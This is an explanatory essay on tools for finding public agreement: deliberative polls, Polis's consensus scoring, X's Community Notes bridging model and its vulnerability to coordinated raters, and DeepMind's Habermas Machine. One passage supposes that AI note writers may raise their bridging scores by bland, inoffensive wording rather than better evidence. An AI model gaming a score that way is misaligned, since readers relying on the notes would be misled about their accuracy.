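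In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. On the most polarised proposals, Republicans and Democrats generally moved closer together, while the control group showed no comparable change. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from about 80% to 40%. A year later, participants voted differently from the control group. The same researchers held an online event on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants and a control group of 671. Participants' opinions shifted mainly towards stronger action on climate change.

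These results are good evidence that the events changed minds, which a single vote at the end could not have shown. They apply to the kind of people who accept such an invitation. A control group cannot show whether the briefing materials left something out, because everyone who attended read the same ones.

Discussion can also push people apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited small groups of liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more than before. A poll of the participants in either city would then have shown more consensus, but they had heard mostly from people who already shared their views.

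Confident speakers may also dominate a mixed group. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied 94 groups of five people who had to agree on a rule for redistributing income. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men when the group decided by majority vote, but not when it had to decide unanimously. The voting rule can therefore affect whose reasons a group hears, even when everyone has an equal vote.

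In 2022, Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more uniform, to move towards the nearer extreme, or to move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. Deliberative polls mix people of different views, use trained moderators and collect opinions confidentially. The Colorado groups were like-minded and had no such structure, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

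### Who stays away when AI runs the discussion

Assemblies are expensive and slow, so some researchers want AI to do part of the work. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that assemblies take so much time that people who have more of it, or who are better organised, can end up over-represented. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly say that town halls and public hearings tend to exclude working parents, shift workers and people who are not fluent in the language. Both papers suggest that AI could let far more people take part by making discussion cheaper to run. The 2021 American event had already used an automated moderator, which managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet participants to speak.

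Making it easier to take part does not make everyone want to. In an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch randomly told respondents that either AI or humans would carry out tasks such as moderating a public discussion. People were less willing to join when told that AI would do these tasks, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as harmful and weaker among those who thought it benefits society. The experiment measured stated willingness, so the gap might be larger or smaller with real invitations.

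On many topics, such as abortion, people's views may have little connection with their attitudes to AI. The risk of a skewed assembly is greatest when the topic is AI itself. Suppose the public is evenly divided on restricting AI in schools, and 5% of those against restrictions accept an invitation to an AI-run assembly, compared with 3% of those in favour. On average, about 63% of the assembly's members would oppose restrictions at the start, and quotas for age, gender and region would not correct the imbalance.

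## How Polis finds statements that opposed groups share

Polis is a free online tool that lets thousands of people join a consultation without talking to one another. Its developers began work in 2012, and governments, campaign groups and companies have since used it to look for common ground. It gives its highest scores to statements that win approval from groups who disagree about other things. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but a statement can still score well for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

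### From votes to groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain how their tool works in *Polis* (2021). The organiser writes a prompt, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds a few statements to start the voting. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements of their own for others to vote on. They cannot reply to other people's statements, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic.

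The software puts the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average of other people's votes on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

It then uses principal component analysis to turn the table into a flat map, where people who vote alike end up close together. The method finds the voting pattern that accounts for the most difference between people, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and uses the two as the map's axes. If people who want more bike lanes also tend to want higher parking charges and fewer new roads, one axis can capture much of their disagreement with drivers.

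Finally, the software sorts people into groups by their position on the map. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that gives the clearest separation, with people close to their own group and far from the others.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

Small and colleagues call the score for each statement group-aware consensus, though it is now better known as group-informed consensus. The software works out the following share for each group and multiplies the shares together:

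share for one group = (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. Adding 1 to the yes votes and 2 to the total keeps a handful of votes from counting for too much. A statement that nobody in a group has voted on gets a share of 1/2 in that group, and a single yes gives it 2/3 instead of 100%.

Suppose everyone votes in a group of 100 and a group of 50. If 80 people in the large group and 45 in the small one agree with a statement, it scores 81/102 × 46/52, or about 0.70. If 100 and 20 agree, it scores 101/102 × 21/52, or about 0.40, although the share of all voters who agree is almost the same.

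| Agreements in the group of 100 | Agreements in the group of 50 | Agreement overall | Score | Approval in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45 | 83% | 0.70 | 80% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 100 | 25 | 83% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 70 | 35 | 70% | 0.48 | 70% |

Multiplying the groups' approval rates lets high approval in one group make up for low approval in another. If everyone in the large group but only half of the small one accepts a statement, it scores slightly higher than a statement that 70% of each group accepts. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which compares methods of choosing representative opinions, avoids this by measuring consensus as the lowest approval in any political group.

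That rule has its own weakness because it can favor a view that almost nobody holds. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who each agree with everyone in their own party, except for one Republican and one Democrat who share a different view. That view has 1% approval in each party, so it beats a statement that every Republican and no Democrat accepts, whose lowest approval is zero. Under the Polis formula, the Republican statement would score higher, at 0.01 against 0.0004, and both scores would be too low for anyone to mistake for consensus.

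Scores from different conversations are not comparable, because each extra group adds another approval rate to multiply. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

### Uber in Taiwan

In 2015 vTaiwan, a public consultation process set up after mass protests, used Polis to ask how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider range of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98. Of the participants, 1,238 voted often enough to be counted.

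These people formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both groups agreed that UberX drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers, that safety came first, and that regulation should be fair. Almost everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport in general.

Small and colleagues point out that several of these topics became divisive when worded differently. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. The designers see this as detail that a fixed questionnaire would have missed. But "fair regulation" is also like Article 29 of the Universal Declaration, in that each side can accept the words and apply them differently. The agreement on insurance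 is better evidence of common ground, because a driver either has a policy or does not.

The organisers took the results into face-to-face talks and then to the government. The agreement did not end the conflict. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed rides, and returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies.

### Bowling Green plans for 2050

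Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. Between 14 February and 17 March 2025, the county asked people on a website called What Could BG Be? what they wanted the area to become. A local strategy firm ran the project with Polis's developers and Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google. The results report, *We Asked. You answered*, lists 1,034,868 votes from 7,890 residents. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas and calls the project the largest town hall in US history.

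Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that at least 80% of respondents could agree on 2,370 of the ideas, or 60% of the total. This means 80% of those who voted on each idea, because agreement from 80% of all participants would have required about 15 million agree votes, and the average idea received only about 260 votes. The 80% is also an ordinary endorsement rate, not group-informed consensus. If one group were five times the size of another, a statement could reach 83% without a single supporter in the smaller group.

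Many of the popular ideas were practical. According to StateScoop, the near-unanimous ones included preserving historic buildings and bringing in more medical specialists so patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Residents also wanted more pavements and less traffic on Scottsville Road. But most disliked the idea of more billboards along the interstate, and promoting the city as an "AI capital" was also unpopular.

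Agreement weakened when ideas specified who would pay or what the law would require. Residents broadly supported affordable housing but disagreed about rent regulation, mandates and taxes to pay for it. They liked bike lanes and trails, but less so when a project meant a large tax increase or less room for cars.

About 100 volunteers, in eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health, reviewed the results and combined them with their own proposals. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), presented to the county's governing body that April, sets out nine priorities. The plan includes developing the riverfront and making healthcare more accessible, both of which match popular ideas from the website. It also emphasizes promoting the region through a shared story of "oneness" and proposes a larger convention centre. The vote helped shape the plan, but 2,370 popular ideas had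 to be narrowed to nine priorities, so the volunteers' judgment mattered at least as much. Planners are now using the votes again to prepare the county's comprehensive plan for 2027, this time separating ideas supported across groups from ideas that divide them.

WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute decided to take the Kentucky project's concept nationwide.

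### Public principles for a chatbot

Taiwan and Bowling Green mostly asked about public policy. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, used Polis to ask a more openly moral question about what rules an AI system should follow. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited roughly a thousand American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted about 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

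The researchers kept statements with high group-informed consensus, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training a language model. About half of the ideas in this public "constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The public list put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it did as well in language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

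The exercise found real common ground between the groups but did not resolve their moral disagreements. The list left out statements that divided them, including one that AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A chatbot will still get questions where liberty and welfare conflict, and a list of only shared principles is little help in answering them.

The exercise has had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

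### Why most statements do well

High agreement is normal on Polis. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, the largest test of the tool so far, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each. Of the 21,432 statements that had at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Among statements with at least seven such votes, 84% of those written by participants reached majority agreement, compared with 70% of those that organisers had prepared before voting began.

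One likely reason is that participants don't have to make trade-offs. A resident of Bowling Green could vote for new parks, better roads, a museum and a railway to Nashville without choosing between them or paying for any. Woodruff and Carlson observed in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* that some of the priorities were in tension with one another and with what was possible. If a county can afford 20 projects, knowing that people like 2,370 of them does little to help it choose. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poorly suited to ranking priorities, and hope to let participants mark which statements matter most to them.

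Platitudes do especially well under these conditions. Nearly everyone will agree that roads should be safe, whether or not a particular scheme for making them safer is any good, so votes for safe roads are almost no evidence about the scheme (their likelihood ratio is close to 1).

The order in which people see statements may raise agreement further. The Taiwan consultation took place before Polis had a system for this, but the software now gives each statement a priority, which sets its chance of appearing next:

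priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here, a is the smoothed share of voters who agree, p is the smoothed share who pass, E is how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and S is the number of votes it has received. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen. The formula includes a but not the share who disagree, so popular statements have an advantage. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone has disagreed with, if they separate people equally well.

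This means that people see many agreeable statements and may write more like them, but it does not change the percentage of voters who agree with any one statement. Gelauff found that a software error made all statements equally likely to appear between March 2025 and July 2026, and suggests comparing conversations from that period with others to measure the effect. Bowling Green's conversation closed in March 2025, the month the error began.

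### Groups that depend on the statements

Polis can only group people by what they have voted on. If a town is divided over abortion but its residents submit statements only about roads, the software will find groups such as drivers and cyclists. Agreement between those groups would not show that opponents on abortion had found common ground. The Bowling Green project stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how its groups related to party, age or income.

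Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they broadly agree about everything. In that case, almost any popular statement will seem to have support from opposed groups.

Gaps in the vote table make the groups less certain. Bowling Green's participants voted on an average of 131 of the 3,940 statements, or about 3%, so Polis would have to fill the other 97% of the table with averages. Those averages pull people who vote rarely towards the centre of the map. To compensate, Polis multiplies a person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. For someone who cast 131 votes, the factor is about 5.5, so a few votes can have a large effect on which group that person joins. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". The final score uses only actual votes, but it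 counts them within groups formed partly from the averages.

Gelauff tested how stable the groups were. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous result, so a conversation's history can affect its outcome. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations without that history, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Neither the original number of groups nor the new one is necessarily right. If two groups became three, the score of a statement with 80% approval in every group would drop from 0.64 to 0.51, even though nobody had changed their vote.

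### Who sets the agenda

The designers wanted to shift control of the agenda from organisers to participants, and they have partly succeeded. In a typical conversation in Gelauff's data, the 23 statements that organisers wrote before voting began made up about 18% of the final set. But moderators can reject anything participants submit, and Polis does not show participants what happened to their statements. Eight days before voting closed in Bowling Green, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that nearly 3,500 of the roughly 5,500 submitted statements remained after moderation.

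Moderators had removed most of the other statements because they repeated existing ideas. Removing repeats saves voters' time, but a moderator has to decide whether "build more flats" repeats "build more homes". Two statements that look alike to a moderator may divide the participants differently. Small and colleagues admit that the system relies on "benevolent moderators".

Early participants also have extra influence. Their statements are available for longer and collect more votes, and early participants who never return don't see later statements. If the first few voters reject a statement or pass on it, the priority formula may keep it from most later participants, including people who would have agreed with it.

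Participants also choose themselves, so, as in the Irish case, a large sample can still be unrepresentative. News reports described Bowling Green's participants as about 10% of the city's residents, but the consultation covered the whole county, where they were closer to 5%. A recent homeowner told Woodruff and Carlson that people who struggle to attend county meetings could take part before work or on a break. That is an advantage over a town hall, but it does not make the 7,890 volunteers a representative sample.

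### A map of opinion

Polis's designers reply to much of this by describing its output as an "emergent map" for use in later stages of decision-making, not as a decision. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) similarly calls the tool a platform for "collective self-representation". Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such results to suggest directions, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

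The reply is reasonable when organisers follow it, as they did in Taiwan. But Polis shows popular statements more often, which a neutral map would not do, and organisers have an incentive to present agreement as a success. Gelauff advises organisers to clean the data and run their own analysis after voting ends, because the groups in a Polis report are only one way to divide the participants.

Polis votes should also be more independent than opinions voiced at a public meeting. Participants hear no speeches and don't know who wrote each statement, so they have less opportunity to copy one another. Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson that residents had judged ideas without knowing whether they came from a neighbour they disliked politically. However, Polis can be set to show participants the emerging groups as they vote, which would make their votes somewhat less independent.

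Voting on Polis involves little exchange of reasons, but discussion afterwards can provide it. In a later vTaiwan consultation on AI, participants met in person to discuss the five statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that an index of consensus rose from 0.44 to 0.47 for a statement on holding AI developers accountable for harm, and from 0.41 to 0.43 for one on preventing AI from reinforcing stereotypes. These changes are small, though the study presents them as evidence that deliberation builds consensus.

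### Discovering agreement and generating it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated and AI that generates statements for people to agree on. They prefer discovery because it can show people that others share their views without doing their thinking for them. They think generation risks replacing deliberation with the machine's wording. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to endorse, is an example of generation.

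Agreement on a statement that Polis finds is also easier to check than agreement on one drafted by a machine. When Polis reports that two groups accept a statement, a person wrote it and the participants voted on it. A critic can look up the votes and argue about whether the wording was too vague. If a machine drafted the statement, the critic must also ask whether it reflects what people had said beforehand.

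In practice, organisers often combine the two. Anthropic's researchers reworded the public's statements before training a model on them, and Bowling Green's volunteers turned thousands of ideas into nine priorities. Jigsaw's AI tool Sensemaker sorted the Bowling Green ideas into topics and wrote summaries. According to one summary, the conversation "showed strong support for expanding arts and culture offerings". Residents had voted on individual proposals for venues and festivals, but not on that sentence. The report marks its AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advises readers to verify its conclusions before relying on them, which they can do because the organisers published all the votes.

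## How Community Notes scores agreement across political lines

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections and context to one another's posts. If a post passes off an old photograph of a flood as today's news, a note underneath might link to the original report. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Community Notes places every rater on a single scale of opinion, unlike Polis, which calculates group-informed consensus from separate groups.

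Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first a note needed at least five ratings, and 84% of them had to be "helpful". A coordinated group could easily exploit that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked for Twitter, add in *Birdwatch* that many people may approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe. The team replaced the rule with one based on approval from people who usually disagree.

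### Rewarding approval from opponents

Bridging-based ranking ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. Ovadya (2022) proposed it in *Bridging-Based Ranking* as an alternative to engagement-based ranking, which shows people whatever they are most likely to click on, watch or comment on. Anger and fear hold attention, so engagement-based ranking gives politicians and journalists a reason to be divisive. In Ovadya's example of a network with a green party and a blue party, bridging puts the one post that both parties liked at the top of a green member's feed, even though no green member wrote it.

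*Bridging Systems* applies bridging to group discussions as well as social media, and Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has yet defined it in a fully rigorous way. Community Notes does, however, have a published formula.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The software counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts each rating like this:

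predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Community Notes models each rating using the note's helpfulness, the rater's leniency and a viewpoint term. Leniency is a rater's tendency to approve notes in general. The viewpoint term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. Approval that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains counts towards the note's helpfulness, which largely determines whether the note appears.

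The software chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who keep approving the same notes. It does this without any labels for who is on the left or the right.

Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes, and the overall average is 0.2. Ninety belong to a camp with a viewpoint of 1, and ten to a camp with a viewpoint of −1.

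| | Helpful ratings in the large camp | Helpful ratings in the small camp | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one. For note B, it gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 in both. Under the 84% rule, only note A would have appeared. Only note B reaches today's main threshold, a helpfulness of 0.40.

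This example leaves out a penalty that pulls all the values towards zero, and pulls helpfulness harder than viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty has the same effect as giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

helpfulness score = average unexplained approval × ratings / (ratings + 9)

A note whose unexplained approval averages 0.5 scores 0.18 after five ratings and needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This stops a few friends from publishing a note by themselves, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

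### The rules now in force

To qualify to appear under the main model, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass further checks, including a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note that qualifies appears after a delay of 30 to 60 minutes. Its status can still change until the note is two weeks old, when X locks it.

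On 10 November 2025 X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has scored them. A note that appears today may therefore have scored below 0.40 on the main model.

### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes that appear are mostly accurate, at least on subjects that experts can check. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid vaccines accurate. Laprevotte also cites studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

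A post receives about 50% fewer reposts if its note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if the note takes about 48 hours, according to evidence cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the think tank ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note.

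Most notes never appear. Laprevotte counts 857,256 new notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. Some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong or unnecessary, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

ISD suggests that people may trust the system partly because it leaves the most controversial posts alone. If so, that trust shows little about how well the method would handle a bitter dispute.

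### Raters who conform and raters who sabotage

In September 2022 the company began to score contributors on how often their ratings matched a note's final status, and required new contributors to reach a high enough score before writing notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% before the change to 36.2% after it, and that those who stayed on that side moved towards the centre. Controversial topics also received relatively few notes.

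Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the shift in ratings as strategic conformity, which would make the ratings less independent, since a rater who guesses the consensus adds nothing to it. The cause is hard to isolate because Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and notes became visible to far more people soon afterwards. Established contributors shifted more than newcomers, which is consistent with conformity but doesn't prove it. The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model adjusts for their viewpoint, even if those raters often disagree with the majority.

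Other raters may try to block notes they know to be good. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published code on about 1.84 million simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. They matched the number of ratings per note and per person to real data. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness and described each person's bias with a single number, as X's model does. In the main tests of sabotage, neither raters nor notes were polarised, and the saboteurs could tell which notes deserved to appear.

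When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, no helpful notes appeared, and all the notes that did appear fell below the standard. X's software discards raters who disagree too often with the final results, but beyond about 12%, the saboteurs had shifted those results enough to avoid being discarded.

A coordinated group targeting only one side's notes needed about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful ones, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised, or chose notes by which side they came from, as few as 5% could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

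The software also made many errors when raters were honest. It typically failed to publish around 40% or more of the helpful notes, and when the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published fell below the standard. Many errors were small, though. With honest, unpolarised raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the software missed just 1.3% of the helpful ones, so sparse ratings probably cause much of the problem.

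Sabotaging a single note takes far fewer people than the 5–20% range might suggest. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be some 58,000 people, and few groups could organise that many. But half of the published notes in Laprevotte's data had no more than about 57 ratings. For 24.4% of the published notes sampled in Laprevotte's own simulation, which approximates X's main model, one hostile rating from an established account was enough to remove the note.

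Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an attempt to organize votes against a note. The owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, but reporters found at least 20 similar appeals on that channel and another. Laprevotte also cites research showing that accounts can manipulate the score by feigning agreement across party lines.

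### Guarantees based on precedent

Such weaknesses are hard to predict because, as Laprevotte points out, bridging-based ranking has no formal statement of what it guarantees. In the present system, another helpful rating can even push a note from just above the threshold to below it, because the rating adds less unexplained approval than the note needs to maintain its average.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that compares each note with earlier decisions. It divides raters into two camps and records, for each camp, the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from strongly partisan people. To appear, a note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published, and no rejected note can have done at least as well as the new one on every measure. The new note also needs a minimum amount of support and must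 still qualify after the software adds one imaginary rating of maximum opposition.

This rule has three provable properties as long as the records and the estimates of raters' leanings stay fixed. If it accepts one note, it must accept any other that does at least as well on all eight measures. An extra supportive rating can never cause an accepted note to be rejected. If a note was published because it compared well with precedents, a single hostile rating cannot invalidate that comparison.

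When Laprevotte applied the rule to the 857,256 notes, it selected 75.4% of those X had published and 35,945 that X had not. Among people X had shown notes to at random, 85.8% of ratings on the added notes were "helpful", compared with 86.5% on the notes X had published but the rule did not select. Using the rule alongside X's system would reduce the share of notes one established account could suppress, from 24.4% to 5.6%. But five such accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%.

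These guarantees make decisions consistent but don't ensure that the notes are true. A precedent can be about any subject, so a note on vaccines might appear because its ratings were stronger than those of five notes about celebrities. If both camps approved those earlier notes for bad reasons, equally bad reasons would be enough for a new note to appear.

### AI writers and the score

X began allowing AI-written notes in 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers including members of the Community Notes team, proposes that both people and AI systems write notes, while only people decide which ones appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI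 notes, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. The gap was wider for notes on politics, at 15.8% for AI and 5.7% for humans.

The institute thinks the AI writers are optimised for the bridging score, whether by design or not, because their notes are well sourced, clear and nonpartisan. Good sources make a note more reliable, but a neutral tone makes it acceptable to both sides whether or not it is right. A writer who aims at the score can therefore raise it either by improving the evidence or by removing anything that might annoy someone.

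The institute treats the higher success rate as a sign of quality, but it measures success with the score the writers may be aiming for. The two groups also do somewhat different work, because AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, while about 18% of human notes concern posts the writer considers accurate. In a fairer test, fact-checkers would assess notes from both groups on the same posts without knowing who wrote them.

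In 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings for AI notes, raters said the note was not needed, a weakness that the success rate does not show. One AI writer correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke.

### What carries over to moral questions

A person who rates a note can follow its link and check whether the photograph is old. Raters of a moral statement, such as "keeping hens in cages is wrong", would have to rely more on their existing views, since a link can't settle the question. The method could still help, because approval from opponents is often better evidence than a larger number of approvals from one side.

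Suppose people on the left approve left-leaning moral claims 90% of the time when the claims are sound and 80% when they are not. Their approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If people on the right approve the same claims 50% of the time when they are sound and 10% when they are not, their approval has a ratio of 5. Approval from the right is more informative because people on the right were inclined to reject the claims. It is also harder to fake, since a campaign that can mobilise only its own side may win a raw majority but cannot supply sincere approval from the other side.

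This defence works when the two camps tend to make different mistakes and the apparent opponents are real ones, but not when both camps share an assumption or benefit from the same arrangement. Wojcik and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a poorly sourced note can win approval by appealing to ideas people take for granted.

In March 1942 both houses of the US Congress passed, by voice vote, a law that made it a crime to disobey the military orders removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. No member of either party recorded a vote against it. Although the two parties disagreed about much else, their agreement on this law did not reveal the injustice, for which Congress apologised in 1988.

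A small minority's objections can have little effect on a bridging score in the same way. Suppose 1,000 equally lenient people rate a moral statement, with 475 on the left, 475 on the right and 50 in a minority whose concerns have nothing to do with left and right. If 80% of each large camp approves and the whole minority objects, overall approval is 76%. With an overall average of 0.2, and ignoring the penalty, the statement's helpfulness is 0.56, compared with 0.60 without the minority. As long as the scale still measured left and right, the minority would have to exceed a quarter of all raters to bring the statement below 0.40. People who cannot rate, such as young children, have no effect on the score.

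The Oversight Board reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that in countries where religion, language, caste and ethnicity divide people in different ways, misleading or harmful notes could appear because the majority groups agree on them. The scale may not measure political differences at all. If raters in a country disagree most consistently about a football star, the software will treat the star's fans and critics as the opposing camps, and agreement between them would be little evidence that political opponents agree.

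A low bridging score is also weak evidence against a moral view. Campaigns for change often begin on one side of a political divide, and Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism. In 1850, a statement that slavery should end everywhere in the United States would have scored lower than a vaguer one that both North and South could accept. The lower score would have accurately reflected their division, but it would have been no reason to think the abolitionists were wrong.

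## How the Habermas Machine drafts statements that groups endorse

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reads a small group's opinions on an issue and, unlike Polis, writes its own statement for the group to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on political questions with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

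### From private opinions to a shared text

Participants worked online in groups of about five. Each had five minutes to privately write an answer to a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?", and answers averaged 65 words. Group members never spoke to one another. Mediators call this arrangement a caucus, in which a go-between meets each party separately, then proposes something they might all accept.

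One language model wrote 16 candidate statements based on the members' opinions. A smaller one, called the reward model, predicted how each member would rank the 16 from what that member had written. The system then combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner, so members saw only statements that had won a simulated election. Members ranked several of these winners, and each member wrote a private critique of the top-ranked statement. The system used the opinions, the critiques and that statement to produce new drafts, which members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the top-ranked statements from the first and second rounds. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

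Both the simulated and the real elections used the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates each chain of victories by its narrowest win and picks the statement with the strongest chains against its rivals. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under this rule, which is useful when a language model has written all the candidates.

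### Endorsement as the training target

DeepMind trained the system on sessions with 2,473 people. It trained the writing model on group statements that participants had rated highly. It trained the reward model mainly on participants' rankings of statements, to predict how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. Neither model was trained to predict whether a statement was true or workable, or whether its endorsers would apply it the same way.

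Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that selecting statements for predicted endorsement, through a simulated election, contributed most to the high endorsement rate in tests that removed parts of the system. A pollster could get a similar result by trying 16 wordings of a question and publishing the most popular. Human mediators also look for wording that everyone can accept, so the aim is legitimate. But because the system is designed to produce high endorsement, the endorsement rate is not an independent measure of how far the group agrees.

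### Liking a text and changing one's mind

Some of the 2024 results show which text people preferred, and others show whether their opinions changed.

| What participants did | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked a machine statement against a human mediator's | 56% preferred the machine's | Liking a text |
| Chose between the first winning statement and the revised one | 64% to 68% preferred the revised one | Liking a text |
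| Chose the best expression of their current view | 66.6% chose the final group statement over their own original opinion | How well a text fits |
| Said whether their view had moved | 30.1% said closer to the group, 60.3% said no change | Opinion change, by their own account |
| Rated their position before and after | Agreement within groups rose by about eight points | Opinion change |

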